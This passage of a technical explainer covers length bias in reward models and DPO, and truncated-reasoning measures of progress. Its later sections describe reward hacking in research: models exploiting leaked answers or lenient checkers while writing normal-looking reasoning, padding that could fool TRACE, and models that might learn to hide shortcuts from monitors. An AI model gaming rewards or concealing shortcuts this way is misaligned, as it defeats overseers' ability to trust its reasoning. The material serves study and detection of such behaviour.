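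The correction had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 went from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. But for open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics. What counts as verbose evidently depends on the task, and outside mathematics it is harder to lengthen an answer and be sure its quality stays the same.

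### A reward that is a sum over tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which roughly doubled answer length in the experiments by Park and colleagues, has no separate reward model to split. But its implicit reward is already divided into one part per token.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, set out where this reward comes from. RLHF looks for the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. With a reward *r* and a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

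$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the starting model's probability for each answer and increases it if the reward is high. The number *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

DPO only ever compares two answers to the same prompt. Both have the same *Z*(*x*), so it cancels, and the first term serves as the reward. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so for an answer of *T* tokens, the implicit reward of the policy in training is

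$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *y*_<*t* is the text before token *t*. Each term is the token's log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the token more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 0.03 at every token, so each token is about 3% more probable than under the starting model. A 400-token answer has a log-ratio of 0.01 per token. Leaving out β, the short answer's total is 100 × 0.03 = 3, and the long answer's total is 400 × 0.01 = 4. The long answer gets the higher reward although each of its tokens contributes a third as much.

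This matters when a model's own reward determines what it learns next. Chen and colleagues had DPO-trained models write several answers to each prompt, ranked the answers by implicit reward, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. After the reward was reduced by 0.023 points per character, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter. The researchers chose that deduction to make winners and losers equally long, which again assumes that better answers are no longer than worse ones.

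### The total or the average?

An obvious remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. The short answer then scores 0.03 and the long one 0.01, so the order reverses. Two more invented answers show what else the division changes. Each begins with the same 100 tokens as the short answer and adds 300 more.

| Answer | Tokens | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 0.03 per token | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0300 |
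| Long, thin answer, 0.01 per token | 400 | 4.0 | 0.0100 |
| Short answer plus 300 neutral tokens at 0 | 400 | 3.0 | 0.0075 |
| Short answer plus 300 useful tokens at 0.02 | 400 | 9.0 | 0.0225 |

In the last row, every part of the answer is useful. The first 100 tokens might give a rule, and the next 300 might give three exceptions that the reader needs to know, each slightly less important than the rule. Each exception raises the total but lowers the average, because it scores below the text before it. The average therefore ranks the complete answer below one without the exceptions. The total ranks the complete answer first, but it would do the same if the extra 300 tokens were padding that training had made slightly more probable.

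Neither rule can distinguish those cases, because a log-ratio measures how much training changed a token's probability, not how much the token helped the reader. In DPO, the total follows from the RLHF objective. Averaging is a practical correction that changes what training optimises.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed another correction, called SamPO. For each training pair, it randomly draws as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, and leaves the longer answer's other tokens out when adding up each answer's log-ratios. In the example, the 100 tokens of the short answer total 3 and the 100 tokens drawn from the long, thin one total 1, so the short answer scores higher.

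They first tested whether DPO's formula causes problems apart from any preference for length in the data. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from one dataset. The preferred answer was longer in every pair of one set and shorter in every pair of the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and measured its average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The model scored 49.7 before training.

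| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred answers were shorter, ordinary DPO damaged the model, lowering its instruction-following score from 37 to 6. Training on the same pairs with SamPO did little harm, but it didn't help on average either. The preferred answers may have differed in quality between the two sets, but that can't explain the gap between DPO and SamPO on the same set.

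In a separate comparison on the full dataset, Lu and colleagues included a version of DPO that averages the log-ratios and then multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers.

| | Answer length on AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 tokens | 10.0% | 49.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 372 tokens | 15.0% | 52.8 |
| DPO with averaging | 283 tokens | 14.5% | 52.4 |
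| SamPO | 339 tokens | 17.6% | 53.0 |

SamPO removed only 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, but it had the best win rate. Averaging removed most of the added length without improving the win rate. With Llama-3-8B, whose answers ordinary DPO had not lengthened, SamPO shortened answers from 422 to 375 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%.

SamPO's effect on length varied with the data. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, it cut the average answer from 250 tokens to 113, and the model's win rate against the starting model rose from 74% to 83%. On summaries of Reddit posts, it lengthened the average answer from 54 tokens to 70, and the win rate rose from 61% to 66%. Removing the effect of token count from the reward can therefore still allow a model to write longer answers when the extra length is useful.

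But SamPO has the same weakness as averaging. It avoids rewarding an answer for being long by ignoring how much useful material the answer contains in total. On average, the sampled total equals the long answer's mean log-ratio multiplied by the short answer's length. For the answer with three useful exceptions, that is 0.0225 × 100 = 2.25, which is less than the short answer's 3.

### When averaging makes answers too short, or fails to

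SimPO, another alternative to DPO, can err in the opposite direction and make answers much too short. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and has no reference model. When Lu and colleagues trained with it on the Anthropic dialogues, answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to send some links, but the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's in 79% of comparisons, so a win rate alone would have hidden the problem. On the Reddit summaries, its short and sometimes ungrammatical output won only 33% of comparisons.

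The averaging may not be the whole cause, since SimPO also drops the comparison with a reference model. SimPO did well with Llama-3-8B, whose answers averaged 375 tokens and won 31.3% of comparisons after correction for length.

Averaging doesn't guarantee short answers either. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) applied DPO with averaged log-ratios to a one-billion-parameter mathematics model to keep length out of the preference signal. Its answers to the AIME 2026 problems still grew from about 24,200 tokens to 32,800. With a limit of 131,000 tokens, accuracy improved on all seven test sets, from 81.8% to 91.3% on AIME 2026. With half that limit, it fell on four of the seven. The preferred answers in the training data came from a much larger model than the rejected ones, and the trained model may have picked up a longer way of working from them, even though the number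 of tokens had been removed from the reward.

### Giving early tokens more weight

Totals, averages and SamPO all treat the tokens within an answer alike. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* that this is a mistake. They compared three chat models with versions trained by DPO and found that DPO had changed the probabilities of early tokens most. Later tokens were already easy to predict from the text before them. Their method multiplies the log-ratio at position *t* by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly less than 1.

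With γ at 0.98, the 100-token answer in the example scores 1.30, the long, thin one scores 0.50, and the one with three useful exceptions scores 1.43. Neutral padding doesn't change the score. This weighting ranks all four answers correctly, which neither the total nor the average does.

The method does this by giving almost no weight to the end of long answers. The token at position 300 has 0.2% of the first token's weight. That may suit chat, where the opening often determines the kind of answer that follows. In a long calculation, the decisive step can come near the end, where it would get almost no credit. Shao and colleagues report gains over ordinary DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, with no loss of general ability on mathematics benchmarks. Those results don't show that a token's position is a good measure of its usefulness.

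### One score for each step

For mathematics, a reasoning step is a more natural unit to score than a token. Given the problem and the solution so far, a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1 for whether the reasoning is correct up to that point. Developers use these scores to choose among several solutions or as rewards during training. They commonly take the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, since one wrong step can invalidate it.

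Scoring steps separately doesn't remove length bias. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened existing solution steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them. The process reward model gave the longer versions higher scores. Because a solution's score is its lowest step score, a solution with many steps also has more chances to get a low one. Both effects favor solutions that put their reasoning in a few long steps.

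CoLD corrects the score *r* of a step *x* with the formula

$$r^*(x)=r(x)\,\sigma(b(x))-c\,\sigma(b(x))-\alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the step, and α is a fixed deduction per token. The bias estimator *b* is a small network meant to capture wordiness beyond the token count. It is trained to correlate strongly with length, and random noise added to its input makes the meaning harder to extract. The constant *c* sets the strength of the correction. In the full version, the process reward model is trained together with the estimator to keep its scores uncorrelated with length while still separating correct steps from incorrect ones.

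Only the last term of the formula directly subtracts the part of the score due to length, which is how Zheng and colleagues describe the whole formula. The first two terms combine to σ(*b*)(*r* − *c*), which scales the distance between the score and *c*. For a step that scores above *c*, a higher σ(*b*) raises the corrected score. Whether this penalizes long steps depends on whether *b* rises or falls with length, and the training term doesn't determine which, because it squares the correlation.

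The tests that add one component at a time are therefore more informative than the formula. In each test, Llama-3-70B wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the process reward model picked one for each problem.

| Process reward model | Correct choices | Average length of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8% | 556 tokens |
| Bias estimator, trained separately | 44.8% | 525 tokens |
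| Bias estimator, trained together | 48.2% | 495 tokens |
| Trained together, with a deduction per token | 49.2% | 313 tokens |

Training the two networks together produced most of the accuracy gain, and the simple deduction produced most of the shortening, so the two effects are largely separate. The model became better at recognising correct steps, and a preference for brevity then removed another 182 tokens without hurting accuracy.

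The full method raised accuracy on the same problems by only 0.2 and 1.0 points when two weaker models wrote the solutions, though it still chose much shorter solutions. Subtracting a fitted curve of score against length, the method whose assumption Lamparth and colleagues criticise, lowered accuracy with Llama-3-70B from 44.8% to 39.0% and made the chosen solutions longer. Its designers intended it for scores of whole answers. Very short steps often fail to state a complete argument, so a step's length is legitimately related to its correctness.

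Even an unbiased process reward model measures whether a step is correct, not whether it is useful. A step that accurately restates the problem can get a high score without bringing the solution any closer.

### One number for the whole answer

A reward based only on the final answer can't be split into length and quality, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Prignano and colleagues say this becomes a bigger problem as a model improves, since an otherwise sound derivation may fail because of a few decisions that GRPO can't single out.

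For the last stage of training their mathematics model, they therefore added a critic, the extra network PPO uses to give each token its own advantage. With the usual value of λ, the factor that weakens the final reward with distance, that reward would have affected only the end of such long responses. They tied λ to response length so that the final reward reaches the first token at half its weight, however long the response is. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 91.4% to 94.0%, which the researchers credit to the critic together with a better starting point. Giving each token its own advantage did not shorten responses, which grew from about 21,100 tokens to 29,900, but the researchers had also doubled the length limit.

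Without a critic, dividing by length can't show which tokens earned the reward. Suppose a correct answer has 800 tokens and an advantage of +1. The model finds and fixes a sign error in 40 of those tokens, and repeats its result in different words in the last 200. GRPO divides by length, so each token gets a weight of 1/800, which gives the correction 0.05 in total and the repetition 0.25. If the model had stopped before repeating itself, the same correction would have got 40/600, or 0.067. Dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the correction's weight the same in both cases, but the repetition still gets five times as much. To find out which passage earned the reward, someone has to compare the model's chance of reaching a correct answer before and after each one.

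## What does cutting the reasoning short reveal?

A researcher can test whether a passage of reasoning helped by stopping the model before and after the passage, making it answer each time, and comparing the results. Answers collected this way are called forced early answers. If a model can already answer correctly after a quarter of its reasoning, the other three quarters did not produce the result. The model may have kept writing after solving the problem, or it may never have needed the reasoning because it had found a way to earn the reward without solving the problem.

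### From cuts to a curve

The procedure starts with a finished response and has four steps:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points, for example after every tenth of its length.
2. At each cut, delete the rest and add a short text that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.
3. Sample several answers from that point.
4. Grade them. The share of right answers estimates the success rate at that cut.

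Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, added a note that time was up and that the model should answer from what it already had. They define the progress of a stretch of reasoning as the change in success rate that it produces. If *p*₀ is the success rate with no reasoning and *p_j* the rate after stretch *j*, then stretch *j* makes progress of *p_j* − *p*_{*j*−1}. Over a whole response of *k* stretches, the intermediate rates cancel:

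$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-p_{j-1})=p_k-p_0$$

Total progress is the final success rate minus the initial one. Padding doesn't change the success rate, so it contributes zero, no matter how long it is or how well a process reward model would score it. If a stretch of reasoning misleads the model, its progress is negative, and a later stretch that corrects the error regains only what was lost.

### Three answers that end at 0.9

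Suppose a model writes three 8,000-token answers to three different problems, and that all three end with a success rate of 0.9.

| Reasoning kept | Steady climb | Finished early | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
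| Average height of the curve | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Length and final accuracy are the same in all three cases. In the steady climb, each 2,000 tokens add 20 percentage points, so a cut anywhere would lower accuracy. In the case where the answer was reached early, the whole gain came in the first 2,000 tokens. In the last column, the reasoning added nothing, perhaps because the problem was easy or the model had memorized it.

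Total progress is 0.8 for both the steady climb and the answer that finished early, so it does not show how soon the work was done. Qu and colleagues measure that with cumulative regret, a term from reinforcement learning for the total shortfall against the best possible behavior:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(p^*_j-p_j\big)$$

averaged over the model's responses. Here *p*\*_*j* is the success rate of the best policy that training could produce with the same budget. Nobody knows that policy, so for their measurements Qu and colleagues substitute an imaginary one that is always right, and they divide the total by the number of tokens. Regret is then the average distance between the curve and 1, which is 0.5 for the steady climb, 0.2 for the answer that finished early and 0.1 for the one known from the start.

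### One model's reasoning, stretch by stretch

Qu and colleagues applied this to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote four responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and to each of 40 medium-difficulty problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The researchers started a new stretch of reasoning wherever a paragraph opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and sampled eight forced answers at each cut.

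In responses with 6 to 10 stretches, accuracy rose steadily as the model kept reasoning. In responses with 41 to 45, later stretches often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. For those long responses, stopping earlier, sampling several forced answers and taking the most common one worked better than using a similar amount of computation on further reasoning.

Responses with more than 40 stretches probably come from harder problems, so their flat curves do not show that length caused the harm. But difficulty can't explain why voting did better, because the votes came from continuing the same responses from earlier points. The model had evidently written enough to find the answer more often than it did. Voting also has an advantage of its own because, like mode accuracy, it is less affected by scattered mistakes than a single answer is.

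The experiment also limited responses to 8,192 tokens. Many of the longest ones may have reached that limit, so we can't tell whether they would have recovered with a higher one. Qu and colleagues also report that long reasoning scored lower than a related model that answers without it. But they counted that model as correct if any of up to 32 attempts was right, which is generous because someone without the answer key couldn't pick out the right attempt.

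### Rewarding progress

A reward for the final answer credits useful and useless stretches of reasoning alike, so Qu and colleagues added a bonus for progress. They call the method Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT). In its reinforcement learning version, the model reasons up to a randomly chosen stretch, then the software samples some responses that answer immediately and others that continue reasoning. The difference in success between the two groups determines the bonus, which training adds to the usual reward for a correct answer.

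They compared this with ordinary GRPO and with a length penalty like Arora and Zanette's. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary GRPO | Length penalty | Progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not tested | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe the gains from the bonus as two to three times those from ordinary GRPO, but the differences are small in percentage points. One model gained 1.4 points with the bonus and 0.5 with GRPO, and the other gained 2.2 and 1.1. Both models had already learned to reason, which left little room for improvement. The length penalty lowered accuracy by almost four points, though this may be due as much to how the penalty interacts with GRPO as to any need for long reasoning.

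The savings in tokens were larger. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model trained for progress matched the starting model's accuracy on AIME 2024 with a fifth of the tokens, and on MATH-500 with about a quarter. It used tokens 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficiently as a model trained with ordinary GRPO. These figures count all the tokens in several sampled responses that vote on an answer. The average response did not shrink much. DeepScaleR's responses stayed around 5,000 tokens when trained with either method and were slightly shorter with the bonus.

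DeepScaleR's accuracy also rose at one stage of training without longer responses. Its developers first trained it with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and accuracy rose while responses got shorter. After they raised the limit to 16,000, accuracy and length both rose. Qu and colleagues found that the model from the end of the first phase had lower regret than the later model at nearly every token budget. It had made more progress per token, although the later model was more accurate.

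### When an early answer is a warning

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of curve in TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), their method for detecting reward hacking. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should be able to get the reward after very little of its reasoning.

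A TRACE curve plots the average reward of the forced answers against the share of the chain of thought that the researchers kept, from 0% to 100%. The reward comes from the same flawed check that the model trained on. The TRACE score is the area under the curve. If the check simply tests correctness, the three invented answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

Each of those scores is 1 minus the regret, so the curve that Qu and colleagues would regard as the best use of tokens is also the most suspicious under TRACE. An early answer can come from efficient reasoning or from a shortcut. The area alone does not distinguish them, so the score needs a baseline. Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the baseline and flag responses that score higher.

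To test this, they trained models with and without planted loopholes, such as a correct answer disguised as the problem's number or a checker that also accepted any negative number. In a mathematics run with leaked answers, the TRACE score rose sharply once the model began to exploit them, while it stayed low in the run without leaks. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, the score of the model trained without leaks fell during training, which suggests that it came to rely on more of its reasoning.

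The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They scored both by F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every hacked response and raises no false alarms. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

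The reader struggled because the hacked reasoning looked normal. One question asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and the leaked answer, 24, appeared before the question as if it were the problem number. The model's written reasoning reached a different result and then switched to 24 at the end. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already give 24. Researchers use counts of self-corrections to show that longer answers contain better reasoning, and such a count could have included this switch.

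### Length as a sign of hacking

In the same mathematics experiment, response length and KL divergence (the distance from the starting model) moved in similar ways in the hacking and honest runs, so neither would have revealed which model was cheating. Because the reward doesn't penalise extra text, training doesn't push a model that copies a leaked answer to write less, and the model can fill the space with plausible working. So neither an ordinary length curve nor growth in length is evidence of whether a model is solving the problems.

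Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Math responses could be no longer than 1,024 tokens, which left little room for the two runs to diverge. Also, none of the loopholes rewarded length. When a reward model does favor long answers, as in the WebGPT runs by Singhal and colleagues, the policy earns more reward by writing longer answers.

TRACE in its standard form would miss that kind of hacking. In the invented padding run on arithmetic problems, the reward model added 0.05 for every 100 tokens. Cutting an 800-token answer to 400 tokens would lower its reward from 0.70 to 0.50. The reward would therefore climb steadily with the share of text kept, as it does in genuine reasoning, while the success rate measured against an answer key would stay at 50%. To detect padding, researchers have to plot correctness, instead of the reward they suspect, against the share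 of text kept.

Padding can raise a TRACE score even when the model isn't exploiting a loophole. If the answer that finished early had stopped after 2,000 tokens, its score would be 0.5, the same as for the steady climb. The 6,000 surplus tokens raise it to 0.8, because the score depends on the share of the reasoning, not the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns to overthink could score higher on everything. They suggest measuring the increase on problems known to be free of loopholes, but did not test this correction. Their threshold would also be too high if the starting model already exploited some of the loopholes.

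### Easy questions

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this test that needs neither a reward nor an answer key. It compares the answers the model gives when its reasoning is cut short with its own final answer, and records how soon at least four out of five agree with it. They gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 grade-school problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint in the prompt. In the median response, the model committed to its final answer after 73% of the reasoning without the hint and after 3% with it.

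We would expect early agreement because the hint stayed in the prompt when the model gave its forced answers. But on some easy problems, the model committed early even without the hint, and when it failed to use the hint, its response often looked like honest reasoning. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing results with a baseline from similar problems and treating early commitment as a reason to look closer, not as proof of hacking.

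Large models settle on an answer early for many ordinary questions, even when there is no loophole to exploit. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests and forced the models to answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, the forced answers closely matched the models' final answers from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, agreement started much lower and rose gradually. The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal activations. Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output, the probes generally predicted the answer earlier in larger models, probably because those models stored more of the facts.

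When a model is forced to answer before it finishes reasoning, its answer is more likely to match its final one on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few options. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that in about half of its multiple-choice examples, the forced answer stayed the same throughout the reasoning. The reasoning on those questions was mostly unnecessary and wasted computation. It is reward hacking only if training rewards the extra text or the model reaches the answer through a flaw in the grading.

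Reasoning Theater also offers some evidence that not all visible reflection is for show. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes recorded a large shift in the expected answer. But the results were inconsistent on whether a given backtrack coincided with the shift.

### What an interruption can hide

A model's reasoning rarely ends mid-argument, so an answer forced at that point may be worse than what the model had worked out. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with letting the model write its own alternative continuations. Qu and colleagues added their note about time running out partly to make the stop look natural.

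The opposite error is also possible, because after that note the model wrote a step-by-step explanation of up to 4,096 tokens before its answer and could use that space to finish the calculation. A high success rate at an early cut therefore does not always mean that the reasoning before it was sufficient. TRACE leaves less room for this in mathematics because it makes the model begin its final answer immediately after the cut. A low success rate is then harder to interpret, since the model may have needed only one more line.

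Even when the interruption is natural, a stretch of reasoning can be useful without improving the forced answers. Suppose a model chooses the right substitution for an integral after 1,000 tokens and needs another 4,000 to work it through. Forced answers will fail at every cut before token 5,000 and succeed after it. Judged by those answers, only the last lines of the calculation contributed, even though they depended on the choice of substitution. *Thought Anchors* (2025) raises this problem and proposes resampling instead. For each sentence, its method generates 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it, then compares the final answers. Sentences that plan and organise the work mattered more than forced answers would suggest. Resampling takes far more compute, because each sample is a full continuation instead of a short answer.

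### Checks near the end

Much of the text that makes no measurable progress is checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in each chain of thought and treated everything after it as reflection. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would help most.

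Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without cutting the reasoning short. They turned the reasoning of large open models on logic puzzles into graphs, in which each node is a claim and links connect it to the earlier claims it follows from. Longer responses contained more verification relative to the claims that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Length had almost no correlation with how well the reasoning concentrated on claims that mattered (−0.05). The analysis covers only puzzles the models solved, so it can't show how often the checks kept a response from failing.

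A small average gain can still be worthwhile. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are right before a final check, which corrects four wrong answers and spoils one right one. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and errors fall by almost a third. The check changes nothing in the other 95 responses, so their curves are flat there. A single response's curve also couldn't show a three-point gain, because with eight forced answers per cut, chance alone typically moves an estimate near 90% by about ten percentage points.

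The model also can't identify in advance which responses need the check. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a seven-billion-parameter model wrote about as many tokens after a first step that was already enough for the right answer as after a wrong one. The extra text after a good first step is unnecessary only in hindsight, because a model that can't distinguish the two cases has to check both or neither. A better way to test the value of checking is to remove it from many responses and count the errors that go uncorrected.

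### When the test becomes a reward

Some researchers train models on what happens when they cut the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defines a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here *p_k* is the probability of the answer after the first *k* of *T* reasoning tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Each distribution here consists of the probabilities of giving and not giving the answer. If CIR is zero, the answer depends only on the question, and cutting the reasoning short never changes it.

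Rewarding a high CIR can backfire, even though a high CIR looks like a sign that the model uses its reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) explains that a model can also raise such a measure by making its reasoning less informative. The final answer then depends more on guessing, so it is likely to change wherever the cut falls. A related method rewarded the model when its answer changed after researchers inserted errors into the reasoning. Models trained this way explored and corrected themselves less, presumably because a model that fixed the inserted error would lose the reward.

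Wang and colleagues expect something similar if developers penalise high TRACE scores, though they did not test this. The model could learn to reveal the shortcut only at the end of its reasoning. Answers forced earlier would then fail, and the curve would look like that of a model that did not use the shortcut.

The progress bonus is partly protected against such tricks. Total progress is the final success rate minus the initial one, so in principle a model could increase it by making its early forced answers worse. But Qu and colleagues take the text before the scored stretch from an earlier version of the model, so the new stretch can't lower the success rate its own progress is measured from. The model is also still rewarded for a correct final answer.

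### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures computation inside the model instead of rewards when the reasoning is cut at different points. A language model processes each token through a series of layers and calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's output. Applying the same calculation to an earlier layer's output gives provisional probabilities. If the provisional probabilities halfway through the layers already resemble the final ones, the remaining layers changed little.

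The researchers compare each layer's provisional probabilities with the final ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response. Words like "and" tend to settle early, while the number after an equals sign often settles late.

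Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five equal groups by the measure and correlated the measure with accuracy across the groups.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |
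| Number of tokens, with the sign reversed | +0.594 |
| Self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence | +0.605 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | +0.687 |

The ratio predicts accuracy much better than assuming longer responses are better, but only somewhat better than assuming shorter ones are. The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations, and shorter length did in 29. The three exceptions for length all came from GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning setting, where longer responses tended to be more accurate. Each correlation is based on only five averages, so it is weak evidence about individual responses. The groups also mix easy and hard questions, and difficulty may affect both measures.

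A second experiment controls for difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. From 48 responses, the researchers kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting, this vote reached 94.7% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for a vote of all 48, and used about half as many tokens. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, when the model has barely begun, so the ratio must reflect a good start more than effort over the whole chain of thought.

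The ratio is an average, so, like an average reward per token, it doesn't show the total. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9% and a right one of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the right one, which had about 710.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the measure selects too many tokens to be informative by itself, and uses it only with a test of which tokens matter for the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest trying it as a detector of reward hacking, but give no results. The measure would be hard to use for tracking a training run, because training that taught a model to reason at greater length could lower the ratio, and so could padding. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's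 reasoning setting, its responses became longer and more accurate while the ratio fell. They suspect that the model spread its computation over more tokens, with less depth in each.
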